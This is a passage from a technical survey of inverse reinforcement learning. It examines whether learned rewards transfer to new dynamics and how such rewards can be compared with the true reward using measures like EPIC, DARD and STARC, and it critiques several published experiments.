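On an Ant with one shortened leg, the method scored 167.1 with four options and 122.6 with two, compared with 134.3 for AIRL and 335.4 for a policy trained on the true reward. On an Ant with legs twice as long, all versions scored between −11.6 and 4.7, compared with 142.9 for the true reward. The clearest gain came when the long-legged Ant had to push a block out of its way. There the method scored 0.55 with four options and AIRL scored 0.02, out of a possible 0.90 or so.

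These scores measure the trained policies, not the rewards. The experimenters moved each policy directly into the new environment without training anything on the frozen rewards, so the results show that policies built from options can be more robust.

Reusing the rewards might bias a new higher-level policy toward certain options. In the paper's convergence analysis, each option recovers the true reward plus its own constant. If one option's constant is 1 higher than the others', ten steps under that option collect 10 extra reward, and the new policy would learn to prefer it whatever the task requires.

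### Restricting what the reward network can encode

A state-only reward can still fit the training maze too closely. Peng, Kanazawa and colleagues (2018), in *Variational Discriminator Bottleneck*, limited this by restricting how much information about the state reaches g and h. In their method, VAIRL, an encoder turns each state into a random code, and the two networks take only the code as input. A penalty limits how far the distribution of codes departs from a fixed Gaussian, which caps the average information a code carries about its state. The penalty's weight, β, rises when the codes exceed the cap and falls when they are below it.

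Telling two sources apart perfectly takes one bit, so a discriminator capped below one bit cannot completely separate the demonstrator from the policy. The cap is meant to produce a smoother reward that gives useful guidance in more places.

Peng and colleagues learned rewards in two mazes, then trained new policies from scratch in left–right mirror images of them. The C-maze is the one-wall maze from the original AIRL experiments, and the S-maze has two internal walls. The table gives means and standard deviations over five runs. The gradient penalty limits abrupt changes in the discriminator, and Sapora and colleagues used the same kind of penalty in their baseline.

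| Method | Mirrored C-maze | Mirrored S-maze |
|---|---|---|
| AIRL | −15.3 ± 7.8 | −0.2 ± 0.1 |
| AIRL with gradient penalty | −9.14 ± 0.4 | −0.14 ± 0.3 |
| VAIRL without the information cap (β = 0) | −25.5 ± 7.2 | 62.3 ± 33.2 |
| VAIRL | −10.0 ± 2.2 | 74.0 ± 38.7 |
| VAIRL with gradient penalty | −9.18 ± 0.4 | 156.5 ± 5.6 |
| Demonstrator | −5.1 | 153.2 |

In the C-maze, the gradient penalty alone did as well as the bottleneck, so the evidence for adding the bottleneck comes from the S-maze. AIRL failed there with or without the gradient penalty, and only the combination of bottleneck and penalty succeeded reliably. Peng and colleagues attribute AIRL's failure to unstable training. The theorem doesn't cover this problem because it assumes that training reaches the optimum.

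Most of VAIRL's gain over AIRL in the S-maze may come from the encoder or its noise rather than the cap on information in the code. With β = 0, which removes the cap but keeps the noise, new policies still averaged 62.3. The cap raised the average to 74.0, but that difference is far smaller than the spread between runs. The cap made a clear difference in the C-maze, where VAIRL without it did worse than ordinary AIRL.

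Adding a bottleneck does not turn a GAIL discriminator into a reusable reward. In the same tests, it changed the scores of GAIL's rewards from −24.6 to −65.6 and from 1.0 to 20.8. The first result is much worse, and the second has a standard deviation of 39.7, so the bottleneck helped reliably only when combined with AIRL's structure.

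## Testing the reward under new dynamics and new goals

A learned reward that only copies the demonstrator can still pass a test in a changed environment. A walking policy responds to the robot's current state, so it may keep working when gravity rises slightly. A reward that restates the old policy, such as AIRL's log π_E, would then train a new policy that also works. In the hall with two doors, a reward like this passes every test in which the goal stays behind the left door.

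### A test that copying cannot pass

An experimenter should first run the old policy, unchanged, in the new environment. If it scores almost as well as a policy trained there on the true reward, the change is too mild to separate a good reward from a copy of the behaviour. Otherwise, the two scores provide a scale for the learned reward:

(learned-reward score − old policy's score) / (true-reward score − old policy's score)

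A score of 0 means that retraining on the learned reward did no better than reusing the old policy, and 1 means that the learned reward worked as well as the true one. In the original AIRL transfer tests, with GAIL's policy as the old policy, the state-only reward scores 0.98 in the maze and 0.51 on the disabled Ant.

The frozen reward should also pass the ordinary retraining test in the original environment, with the same controls. A reward that fails there can fail in the new environment even if it does not depend on the dynamics.

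One changed environment is seldom enough. In the hall example, swapping the rooms exposes one wrong reward, and letting the agent wait exposes another.

### The disabled Ant after 2017

Several groups have repeated the test in which a reward learned on a healthy Ant is used to train an Ant with two shrunken, disabled legs. Ni and colleagues used state-only rewards and trained the new policies with soft actor-critic. These policies scored 141.1 with f-IRL's reward and 145.5 with the maximum-entropy reward. They also list scores of 130.3 for AIRL, 315.5 for the true reward and −29.9 for the policy GAIL learned on the healthy Ant.

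Ni and colleagues give GAIL's score on the disabled Ant as −29.9, but that is its score in the maze. They state that they took the AIRL and GAIL results from Fu and colleagues, whose paper gives −58.8 for GAIL on the disabled Ant. The true-reward score does match that paper. The error doesn't change the ranking, since GAIL's policy failed either way.

The difference in optimisers matters more. Fu and colleagues trained their policies with trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), a forerunner of PPO, so f-IRL's 11-point lead over AIRL could come from its use of soft actor-critic instead of from its reward. When Ni and colleagues ran AIRL themselves, they couldn't match its published score. They also report a score of 232.5 for f-IRL, but it comes from the best seed with up to 50 demonstrations, and they compare it with the same unselected scores for the other methods.

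Soft actor-critic, the optimiser f-IRL uses, can probably score far higher than the 315.5 reported for training on the true reward. Arnob (2020), in *Off-Policy Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, trained it on the disabled Ant's true reward and averaged 1,089 over ten seeds. If both groups used the same reward and episode length, f-IRL's policies reached about 13% of the score their optimiser could achieve, rather than the 45% calculated from the published table.

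Arnob also adapted AIRL to soft actor-critic, which reuses old samples and so needs fewer steps in the environment. In a single-seed test on the healthy Ant, imitation went best when the policy was trained on only the state-only part of the reward, g(s), without AIRL's usual −log π term. Soft actor-critic already includes an entropy bonus, so that term would have counted it twice.

With this choice, a state-only reward no longer hurt imitation. The method beat DAC, the algorithm that learns a reward for episode endings, on the Hopper and Walker and roughly equalled it on the Half-Cheetah and Ant. Transfer was less successful. Retrained policies reached the goal in the maze with the moved wall, but their scores varied widely between seeds, and retrained policies failed on the disabled Ant.

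Arnob suggests that the leg sizes in the original test may have happened to suit the original algorithm. However, soft actor-critic learned to move the same body when given the true reward, so the body alone can't explain the failure. The learned reward may have been wrong, or retraining may have failed because it started from the weights of the policy that had imitated the healthy Ant. Arnob notes that such a policy explores little.

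The maze results support that concern. Starting episodes from varied positions, reached by running a trained policy for up to 100 steps, raised the scores and made them more consistent. In another version, the policy combined several smaller networks, and a separate network set how much each contributed. Retraining only that separate network failed in the maze, so new mixtures of the old skills were not enough. Training a new policy from random weights on the frozen Ant reward would show whether the reward was the problem.

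### Whether AIRL or its optimiser is to blame

*On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defends AIRL against three criticisms: that its linking condition is too idealised, that the proof of reward recovery is unclear, and that the method may break down when the number of states is very large. The defence relies on the rank condition, which the paper argues large environments almost always satisfy. Poor transfer would then come from the optimiser. The mathematics doesn't establish this, but the experiments give it some support.

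Suppose the learned state-only reward differs from the true one by b(s). If both explain the same behaviour, some function u of the state satisfies, for every state and action,

b(s) = γ E[u(s′) | s,a] − u(s)

The paper averages this equation over the demonstrator's actions, which gives (γP − I)u = b, where P is the matrix of transition probabilities between states. It then lets γ approach 1. If the rank of P − I is one less than the number of states, the only solutions of (P − I)u = 0 are constants, and the paper concludes that u and b must be constant.

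This conclusion sets b to zero, but b is the error the proof is supposed to rule out. If b can be nonzero, any function u satisfies the averaged equation for some b, so the hall and its two rooms can meet the rank condition and still allow two different rewards.

A separate weakness of the argument about large environments is its assumption that any state can follow any other. Since P is usually unknown, the paper models each of its rows as a random draw under this assumption. It proves that P − I then has one singular value of exactly 0, while the others approach 1 as the number of states grows, so the matrix is not close to losing more rank. Simulations with 900 and 2,500 states are consistent with this result, although the singular values move away from 1 as barriers make more transitions impossible.

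In a maze or robot task, one step leads only to nearby states. On a ring of 900 states where the policy moves left or right with equal probability, the rank condition holds, but the smallest non-zero singular value is about 0.00002. With 2,500 states, it falls to 0.000003. The random model therefore gives little reassurance about the environments in which people test AIRL.

The experiments are more informative because they vary the two optimisers separately. PPO or soft actor-critic trained the policy while AIRL learned the reward, and either could then train the new policy. The five transfers included three pairs of mazes, the disabled Ant and an Ant with legs twice as long. With soft actor-critic in the new environment, rewards learned with PPO came close to the true reward's results in all five cases. Rewards learned with soft actor-critic did poorly. Since the optimiser in the new environment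 was the same, the difference must come from the rewards.

*On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* attributes this difference to the variance of importance weights, which correct for reusing another policy's samples. Standard soft actor-critic doesn't use such weights, so the doubled entropy bonus is a more direct explanation. The difference also fits other results on the disabled Ant, where AIRL originally succeeded with TRPO and Arnob failed with soft actor-critic.

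Anyone repeating the experiment should check which function to transfer. The published algorithm specifies log D − log(1 − D), but this would be zero everywhere after perfect imitation, so the successful runs presumably transferred g alone.

### Removing next-state information

A state-only reward can't represent the cost of effort, so Luo and colleagues looked for a reward that keeps the action and still transfers. In their method, DARL, one network turns the state into a code and another does the same for the action. The discriminator receives only the combined code, z. A further network, q, tries to predict the next state from z, and the encoders pay a penalty for helping it:

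η ( E[log q(s′|z)] − E[log q(s̃′|z)] )

Here s̃′ is a next state taken from another transition. The penalty is large when the code makes the real next state much easier to predict than a random one. If q predicts well enough, the expression in brackets is an upper bound on the mutual information between z and s′.

The idea is that a state–action reward can include shaping only if the network can infer, at least implicitly, where the action leads. Otherwise, it can't store γΦ(s′) for the old dynamics.

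But a penalty strong enough to remove all information about the next state would also remove the true reward. In the hall example, an agent in the goal room always goes to the hall next, so any code that marks the goal room carries information about the next state. The conflict is worse on a robot, where the next state closely resembles the current one.

DARL therefore depends on choosing η well. Luo and colleagues set it to 0.0003 for the Hopper and Walker, 0.01 for the Half-Cheetah and 1 for the Ant, so the largest value is more than 3,000 times the smallest. Someone with only demonstrations would struggle to find the right value.

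To reduce the policy dependence seen in the grid of saved discriminators, DARL saves its encoders and discriminator every five iterations and averages the rewards of all the copies, about 100 in a full run.

For the transfer test, Luo and colleagues drew 20 gravity settings between −18.0 and −5.3 (normal gravity is −9.81) and picked one at random before each trajectory. They trained new policies with PPO on each frozen reward and measured how often the learned and true returns moved together, as they did when comparing GAIL with and without old data.

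| Robot | DARL | AIRL, state-only | AIRL, state–action | GAIL with information bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.32 |
| Half-Cheetah | 0.92 | 0.29 | 0.51 | 0.46 |
| Hopper | 0.93 | 0.56 | 0.24 | 0.87 |
| Walker | 0.94 | 0.61 | 0.42 | 0.69 |

The chance level of one half assumes that at least one of the returns is equally likely to rise or fall. Chance agreement is higher when both tend to rise. For example, two unrelated returns that each rise on 80% of updates would agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). State-only AIRL's 0.57 on the Ant is therefore hard to tell from chance, and its 0.29 on the Half-Cheetah means that the learned and true returns usually moved in opposite directions. The policy trained alongside that Half-Cheetah reward had averaged 4,245, above the demonstrator's 3,930.

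Episode length could inflate the agreement on the three robots other than Half-Cheetah. DARL's reward is always positive, and the true rewards for those robots include a bonus for staying upright, so a policy that stays up longer tends to score higher on both. Even a constant reward might beat 0.5 on these robots. Half-Cheetah episodes have a fixed length, so DARL's 0.92 on that robot is the strongest evidence among its four results.

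Agreement also ignores the size of each change, and it is computed for each reward only on the policies trained with that reward. The learning curves provide a second measure. Policies trained on DARL's rewards learned faster than those trained on the true reward and performed about as well. The other adversarial rewards failed to train a policy.

The experiments used PPO to train every policy, so soft actor-critic can't explain AIRL's failure here. Another difference is that g was a neural network with three hidden layers, whereas Fu and colleagues used a linear g on the Ant.

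The ablations help separate the two kinds of dependence. On the Half-Cheetah, averaging alone (η = 0) was enough under normal gravity, but transfer to changed gravity also required the penalty. Setting η too high made the reward worse, presumably because the codes lost useful information. Saving discriminators more often improved results in both settings. No robot reached the demonstrator's level when both the averaging and the penalty were removed.

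The Hopper is an exception. Under normal gravity, new policies trained on DARL's reward did not reach the demonstrator's level, and removing the penalty helped. The reward's agreement of 0.93 under changed gravity therefore doesn't guarantee that a new policy can fully learn the task from it.

Luo and colleagues also tested copying by running GAIL's old policy unchanged under the new gravity settings, and say that DARL's policies did no worse than it. When they changed joint damping as well as gravity, the old policy still worked on the Ant and did much better than new policies trained on DARL's reward. They suggest that the Ant's large state space made it hard for the encoders to remove the dynamics.

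### New starting points and goals

A reward can also fail when the dynamics stay the same but the agent starts somewhere new. On the six-square board, an agent that starts in A can never reach E, because the only way in is through G, where the agent stays once it arrives. Training from A therefore never tests the reward for E. Suppose the network gives 0.2 for every step that ends in E. An agent that starts there can move up to G and earn 1, or push against the edge forever and earn 0.2 × 10 = 2. It therefore stays in E, although the same reward works perfectly from A.

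Maximum-entropy training makes this kind of error likely because it can assign high reward to states all along the demonstrated routes. If every demonstrator approached the goal from the south, an agent starting in the west might head for the southern route instead of the goal.

BC-IRL, which Szot and colleagues introduced in 2023, adjusts the reward so that a policy trained on it matches the demonstrations better. *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* contrasts this objective with that of methods that maximise reward around the demonstrations. Under BC-IRL, a high reward on the demonstrated route helps only if it leads the policy to act as the demonstrator did.

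Matching the demonstrations still doesn't identify the true reward. If the policy trains fully after each change to the reward, log π_E, the log-probability the expert policy assigns to an action, can match the demonstrations as well as a reward for reaching the goal. Any advantage in new situations must therefore come from how the network extrapolates, or from stopping the policy's training early, which favours rewards that a policy can learn from quickly. Sapora and colleagues evolved their shaping terms directly for fast learning.

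Changing the goal is a harder test of a reward than changing the starting point. A reward that depends only on the point's position will still send the point to G after the experimenter moves the goal to D. To follow the change, the network must receive the goal as an input and learn from demonstrations with several goals. A fair test then uses goals that did not appear in the demonstrations.

### Demonstrations from several environments

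The most direct way to remove dynamics dependence is to watch the demonstrator under more than one set of dynamics. In the hall, let d be how much more the reward gives for choosing the left door than the right, and e how much more it gives in the goal room than in the empty one. A maximum-entropy demonstrator with γ = 0.9 goes left 90% of the time, so

d + 0.9e = log(0.9/0.1) = 2.20

A liking for the left door explains this as well as a liking for the goal room. After the rooms swap, the same demonstrator goes right 90% of the time, which gives

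d − 0.9e = −2.20

The only solution is d = 0 and e = 2.44, so the door itself doesn't matter. The value of being in the hall is still unknown, and finding it would take a third environment where the agent can wait.

Changing an object's weight or a simulator's road surface may take little effort, but each new environment requires more demonstrations, which take a skilled person's time. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, therefore let the algorithm choose the environment for the next demonstration.

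For each environment P, they calculate a matrix H_P that measures how much the demonstrator's policy there would change if each part of the reward changed. The matrix is zero for changes that behaviour in P can't reveal, such as shaping. Adding up the matrices from all demonstrations so far gives H_k. The algorithm then picks the environment with the largest value of

‖H_k^(−1/2) H_P H_k^(−1/2)‖

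This quantity is large when P would reveal a lot about a part of the reward that earlier demonstrations left uncertain. In the hall, another demonstration with the rooms in their original places would only measure d + 0.9e again, so the swapped rooms are more useful. The experiments use a closely related formula based on a determinant. Since H_P depends on the unknown true reward, the algorithm first cycles through the environments until its estimate of that reward is good enough to guide the choice.

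Villin and colleagues prove that, after this warm-up, the worst loss of return across the available environments falls roughly in proportion to the number of demonstrations, regardless of the number of environments. In an environment outside that set, some error can remain permanently if good behaviour there depends on a part of the reward that none of the available environments reveals.

The tests of the method used random worlds with 20 states and five actions. Each algorithm received 100 demonstrations from a set of ten dynamics, or from one of the ten if it could use only one. The table gives the worst loss of return, multiplied by 100, over 1,000 new dynamics. The ten dynamics all differ from each other to a similar degree in the even set, while in the uneven set some are alike and others are distinct.

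| Method | Even set | Uneven set |
|---|---|---|
| Reward, active choice from the start | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Reward, active choice after warm-up | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Reward, earlier environment-design method | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| Reward, each environment in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Reward, one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| GAIL's reward, one environment | 26.62 | 96.06 |
| Copied policy, one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |
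| Copied policy, trained for robustness across environments | 4.91 | 24.47 |

In both sets, a reward learned in one environment did worse than copying the demonstrator in that environment. The reward could depend on both state and action, so nothing prevented it from encoding that environment's dynamics. In the even set, most of the improvement came from using several environments rather than one, and choosing among them added little. Imitation designed for robustness also did fairly well in that set.

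In the uneven set, visiting the environments in turn was barely better than copying a policy from one of them, while choosing them actively cut the loss by about a third. The active method concentrated on environments whose rewards transferred well to most of the others and on the most isolated one.

In a second experiment, the algorithm could choose among 100 mazes, each with 49 squares and three possible goals. Without a warm-up, active choice reached the same loss after 20 demonstrations as visiting the mazes in turn did after 100. With a warm-up, it caught up after about 60 demonstrations. The algorithm often chose unsolvable mazes. When walls block every goal but leave the rest of the maze open, a maximum-entropy demonstrator wanders at random, which shows that it values all the reachable squares equally.

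These results come from small environments in which Villin and colleagues could calculate optimal policies exactly. The reward was linear in known features, and the algorithm was given the demonstrator's noise level. They propose extending the method to neural networks by using the last hidden layer's outputs as the features and measuring information only about the final layer's weights. Those features would be learned in the training environments, so they could still encode those environments' dynamics.

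## Comparing learned rewards with the true one directly

Testing a learned reward by training new policies on it is slow, and a weak optimiser can cause a low score even when the reward is good. An experimenter who knows the true reward can avoid both problems by evaluating the two rewards on the same transitions and measuring how closely they agree. The usual measure, the Pearson correlation ρ, is 1 when one reward is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant, −1 when the multiple is negative, and 0 when the two have no linear relationship.

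Shaping makes direct comparison with the true reward unreliable. On the six-square board, the three steps of the direct route earn 0, 0 and 1 under the true reward, and 2.5, −4.1 and 0 under the version shaped with arbitrary potentials. The two rewards have the same best policy, but their correlation on these steps is only 0.14.

Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022) give a larger example in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*. In their Bouncing Balls task, an agent steers to a goal among moving balls. They shaped the true reward using the agent's distance from the goal. The shaped reward had a correlation of about 0.18 with the true one, but new policies trained on it scored 12.0 by the true reward, compared with 9.6 for policies trained on the true reward itself.

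Raw correlation can also be too high. Adding the same large shaping term to a reward and to its negative makes the two correlate strongly because the shared term dominates both, even though the best policy for one is the worst for the other. These errors are especially likely in inverse reinforcement learning because methods such as IQ-Learn and the basic form of AIRL return rewards that contain shaping.

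### The EPIC distance

Gleave and colleagues designed the *Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison* (EPIC) distance to ignore shaping. It takes three steps.

**Remove the shaping.** For each state s, let m(s) be the average reward for leaving s with a random action and landing in a random state. Let m̄ be the average of m over all states. Each transition then gets the adjusted reward

C(s,a,s′) = R(s,a,s′) + γm(s′) − m(s) − γm̄

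Shaping a reward with potential Φ changes m(s) by −Φ(s) plus a constant. The added terms therefore cancel the shaping, whatever Φ is.

To check the cancellation on the board with short sums, suppose that A, B, C and G are the only states, each equally likely, and that γ = 0.9. Under the true reward, m is 0.25 in A, B and C and 0 in G. Under the shaped reward, m is 0.05 in A, −2.95 in B, 1.05 in C and 1.8 in G, with an average of −0.0125. The adjusted shaped reward for moving from A to B is 2.5 − 0.9 × 2.95 − 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.0125 ≈ −0.19, the same as the adjusted true reward for that move.

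| Step | True reward | Shaped reward | Either reward, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 0 | 2.5 | −0.19 |
| B to C | 0 | −4.1 | −0.19 |
| C to G | 1 | 0 | 0.58 |

The experimenter chooses a *coverage distribution*, a set of weighted transitions, and calculates the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over it.

**Convert the correlation to a distance.**

D = √((1 − ρ)/2)

The distance between a learned reward and the true one is 0 if they differ only by shaping and positive scaling, about 0.71 if they are uncorrelated, and 1 if they are exact opposites.

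EPIC also ignores added constants, so when a policy can end an episode early, a learned reward at distance 0 from the true one may still train it to do the opposite of the task. Including the absorbing state in the comparison would reveal a constant that is added only until the episode ends.

On a robot, the averages have to be estimated from samples. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) notes that computing the adjustment exactly requires every transition, which is feasible only in small environments. Using samples, Gleave and colleagues made 25 comparisons on a simple movement task in 17 seconds, and estimated that training policies for the same comparisons would take about four hours.

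They also prove that a small distance limits the harm from using the wrong reward. If an agent follows the best policy for the learned reward instead of the best policy for the true reward R, its loss of true return is at most

16 K ‖R‖ D / (1 − γ)

where ‖R‖ measures the size of the true reward. K is the largest factor by which either policy makes a transition more often than the coverage distribution includes it. If either policy makes a transition that the coverage omits, no finite K exists and the guarantee fails.

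The bound is loose even with ideal coverage. For a reward that is always +1 or −1, no policy can lose more than 2/(1 − γ), so the bound is informative only when D is below 0.125. A large distance also doesn't prove that policies will do badly. For example, if actions had no effect on the next state, all policies would do equally well under any state-only reward.

### Distances in PointMaze

Gleave and colleagues measured EPIC distances for the PointMaze rewards on which they also trained new policies. They used transitions from a policy acting at random, from the demonstrator, and from a mixture that switched between the two with 5% probability at each step. The last column converts the distance measured on the mixture to an approximate correlation, using ρ = 1 − 2D².

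| Reward | Distance, random | Distance, demonstrator | Distance, mixed | Correlation, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from labels | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | 0.999 |
| Learned from preferences | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | 0.994 |
| AIRL, state-only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | 0.67 |
| AIRL, state–action | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | −0.60 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.00005 | 0.397 | 0.68 |

Even after shaping is removed, the state–action AIRL reward correlates negatively with the true reward, so it is further from the true reward than an unrelated function would be. It tends to be lower where the true reward is higher, yet the policy trained with it imitated the expert well.

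New policies trained on the state-only AIRL reward failed in the same maze, even though that reward had a correlation of 0.67 with the true one. The two rewards on which new policies trained successfully both had correlations above 0.99. Five rewards in one maze can't establish a general threshold, but they show that a moderately high correlation doesn't guarantee that new policies can be trained successfully on a reward.

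The distance also tracked reward quality during training. Gleave and colleagues saved checkpoints of each learned reward, trained new policies on them, and compared those policies' loss of true return with the checkpoints' distance from the true reward. The two rose and fell together, dropping quickly for rewards learned from labels and preferences, and more slowly and erratically for AIRL. An experimenter with the true reward could therefore use the distance to choose a checkpoint without training a policy on each one.

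This test was fairly easy because the good and bad rewards were so far apart. Two rival measures also tracked the loss of return. One correlates the total rewards of episodes, and the other searches for the shaping and scale that bring two rewards closest together. The result therefore supports measuring rewards directly more than it supports EPIC over its rivals.

### Mirage and the choice of coverage

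Gleave and colleagues designed the Mirage reward, which overvalues one spot behind the wall, to make distance measures fail. Random movement rarely reaches that spot, and the demonstrator never goes near it. On random transitions, Mirage therefore looks better than the reward learned from labels, and on the demonstrator's transitions it looks almost perfect.

On mixed transitions, Mirage's distance rises to 0.397, close to that of the state-only AIRL reward. The error shows up in this mixture because the demonstrator's actions often take the point around the wall, and random actions then move it off the usual route.

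An unusually wide confidence interval for the distance is a reason to collect more varied data. On random transitions, the 95% interval for Mirage's distance runs from 0.003 to 0.035, whereas the interval for the reward learned from labels runs from 0.0355 to 0.0361. A few visits to the overvalued spot could produce Mirage's wide interval. A narrow interval proves little, however, if no sample reached the error.

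The transitions used to compare rewards should include plausible mistakes as well as good behaviour, but not every conceivable transition. When Gleave and colleagues confined random movement to a tiny square away from the goal, the order of the two learned rewards reversed, with a distance of 0.705 for the reward learned from labels and 0.558 for the state–action AIRL reward. When they drew the parts of each state independently, which produced jumps that the maze doesn't allow, the order was right but the distances were closer together, at 0.398 and 0.628.

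The regret bound suggests also using data from the policy that scores highest under the learned reward. A new policy trained on Mirage would go to the overvalued spot, and adding its transitions to the coverage would reveal the error. Training this policy makes the comparison slower, but someone who has already retrained one can reuse its recorded behaviour, including the early mistakes.

Coverage also determines whether the EPIC distance reveals that a reward depends on the dynamics. In the hall with two doors, the true reward is 2.44 for acting in the goal room, and AIRL's ideal reward is log π_E. On transitions from an agent that picks doors at random, the distance between these rewards is about 0.003. After the rooms swap, the same agent's transitions give a distance of 0.82. Neither reward has changed, but the transitions now include the left door leading to the empty room.

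To predict transfer, an experimenter should therefore include transitions from the new environment when measuring the distance. Gleave and colleagues measured it only in the original maze, where a low distance also predicted success after the wall moved. But none of their rewards worked in the original maze and then failed after the wall moved, so the result doesn't test whether the distance can identify such a reward.

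### Correlating episode returns

Many papers sum the learned and true rewards over whole episodes and correlate the totals. One advantage is that shaping doesn't change the correlation if all episodes have the same length, starting state and final state, because it then changes every total by the same amount.

This fails when starting states vary. Suppose half the episodes start in state X and half in Y, and both rewards contain a large potential that differs between X and Y. The starting state then largely determines both episode returns, so their correlation approaches 1 however different the tasks are. If the two potentials have opposite signs, it approaches −1. In a task where a point moves along a line from a random position, Gleave and colleagues measured a distance of 0.56 between the episode returns of two equivalent rewards, which corresponds to a correlation of only 0.37.

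Return correlation detects some similarities that EPIC misses. On the Hopper, the EPIC distance between rewards for running and for backflipping was about 0.71, as expected for unrelated rewards. The distance based on return correlation was lower when both rewards favored movement in the same direction.

Garg and colleagues report some of the highest correlations between a learned reward and the true one. On Hopper, the correlation between episode totals of the learned and true rewards was 0.99 for IQ-Learn, 0.90 for GAIL and 0.72 for SQIL, which gives a fixed reward of 1 for demonstrated steps and 0 for the learner's. IQ-Learn's correlations were 0.99 on CartPole, 0.92 on LunarLander, 0.86 on Half-Cheetah and 0.67 on the Atari game Pong.

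Episode length could produce some of these figures. CartPole, where an agent balances a pole on a cart, gives a reward of 1 per step until the pole falls, so any constant positive reward would have a return correlation of exactly 1. The Hopper task includes a bonus for staying upright. GAIL's original reward becomes a positive constant at convergence, and even that constant would give higher totals to longer episodes. A correlation of 0.90 on the Hopper is therefore compatible with a reward that contains no information about hopping.

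A simple control is to correlate episode length with the true return and see how much the learned reward adds. Half-Cheetah episodes have a fixed length, so the correlation of 0.86 there is more informative than the 0.99 on CartPole.

The choice of episodes matters as much as their length. *Reward-free World Models for Online Imitation Learning* (2024) plots recovered against true rewards on a running task and finds a positive correlation, but the data are five trajectories from the trained model's own policy. Such data can show that the reward distinguishes better from worse moments of competent running, but not whether it would help a new policy learn to get up to speed.

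Correlation along the demonstrator's own path is even weaker evidence. On the board, for example, one learned reward is correct except that it adds 0.1 for each step that ends in D. A demonstrator that goes straight to G never enters D, so the learned and true rewards have a correlation of 1 on its transitions. But the best policy for the learned reward goes to D and stays there. *IR³* makes the more general point that a reward can match the true one on average and differ where it most influences policy updates.

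A low correlation on demonstrations can also mislead. Skilled episodes differ little in true return, so small errors in the learned reward change the correlation a lot. In PointMaze, the preference reward trained new policies well, but its return-based distance was 0.025 on random episodes and 0.360 on the demonstrator's. The state-only AIRL reward, a bad one, had distances of 0.549 and 0.523. Its distance was 22 times the preference reward's on random episodes but less than twice as large on demonstrations. Mirage's distance on demonstrations was almost zero.

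### Taking the dynamics into account

A learned reward can have a high EPIC distance from the true reward even if the two agree on every possible transition. To remove shaping, EPIC averages over random pairs of states, including impossible transitions such as moving through the wall from A to G. A network that takes the next state as input was never trained on these transitions, so its outputs for them can be arbitrary.

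In Bouncing Balls, Wulfe and colleagues fitted a network to the shaped reward. Its EPIC distance from the true reward was 0.690, almost that of an unrelated function, but new policies trained on it did as well as those trained on the shaped reward itself, scoring 12.0. Their alternative, the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD), uses a model of the environment to sample next states, nearly all of which could occur, and gave a distance of 0.028.

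On Reacher, a simulated arm, DARD also ranked two learned rewards correctly where EPIC had them the wrong way round:

| Reward on Reacher | EPIC | DARD | Return of new policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted to the shaped reward | 0.182 | 0.050 | 82.3 |
| Learned from preferences | 0.165 | 0.064 | 32.8 |

The gap in DARD is tiny compared with the large drop in return, so a distance that ranks rewards correctly may still not show how much an error will lower return.

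Impossible jumps are unlikely to explain AIRL's large distances in PointMaze, because the rewards it learned there depended on the state, or on the state and action, but not on the next state. Those rewards also failed in retraining. DARD would be a poor choice in that maze anyway, because one small step barely changes the true reward, so noise in the network dominates the comparison. Wulfe and colleagues measured a DARD distance of 0.195 and an EPIC distance of 0.015 there for a reward fitted to labels.

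*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) defines a family of distances that are zero exactly when two rewards rank all policies in an environment the same way. These distances ignore shaping, and they ignore how a reward varies between possible next states as long as its average for each action is unchanged. The distance between log π_E and the true reward would be zero in the original hall and positive after the swap. Unlike EPIC, STARC distances bound the worst loss of return both above and below, as a share of the range of returns that policies can achieve.

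Skalse and colleagues compared 49,152 pairs of rewards in random environments with 32 states. The correlation with the loss of return was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for a comparable STARC distance.

The advantage is less clear on robots, where STARC also has to rely on samples. On Reacher, it estimated a distance of 0.90 between the true reward and a shaped version of it, although the exact distance is 0. A random reward scored 1.38 and the negated true reward 1.71. The order was right, but without those two reference points nobody could read 0.90 as a sign of equivalence. Any such comparison would be easier to interpret if it included a shaped copy, a random reward and the negated true reward.

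All these distances require a reference reward to compare the learned one with. For users who don't know the true reward, Gleave and colleagues suggest learning several rewards with different methods or data and looking for clusters, because a reward that several methods arrive at is more likely to be right. Agreement is weaker evidence when the methods are prone to the same errors. Several networks trained on the same demonstrations could all overvalue the same square, and a coverage distribution made from those demonstrations would also miss the error.

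## Repeating the run with other seeds and settings

Someone who doesn't know the true reward can still run the same algorithm several times and compare the rewards it learns. Each run has a *seed*, a number that fixes random choices such as the network's starting weights and the actions the policy tries. Papers usually average the true returns of policies from several seeds, which shows how well a method works overall but not whether the runs learned the same reward.

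These returns usually come from policies trained alongside the reward, which can do well even if the reward is bad. Two rewards can also differ even when new policies trained on each of them score highly. In the hall with two doors, a reward for reaching the goal room and a reward for repeating the demonstrator's choices train the same behaviour until the rooms are swapped.

### Several rewards and several policies on each

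A *crossed design* separates chance in learning the reward from chance in retraining. The experimenter learns several rewards with different seeds, freezes them, and trains several new policies on each one, using the same retraining seeds every time. Here is an invented example with true returns out of 100:

| | Retraining seed 1 | Retraining seed 2 | Retraining seed 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
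| First reward | 90 | 88 | 92 | 90 |
| Second reward | 85 | 91 | 88 | 88 |
| Third reward | 20 | 15 | 25 | 20 |

Two of the three rewards work and one fails, so the overall mean of 66 is not typical of any of them. Differences between rewards account for 99% of the variance. The three retraining seeds average 65, 65 and 68, so none gave unusually good results.

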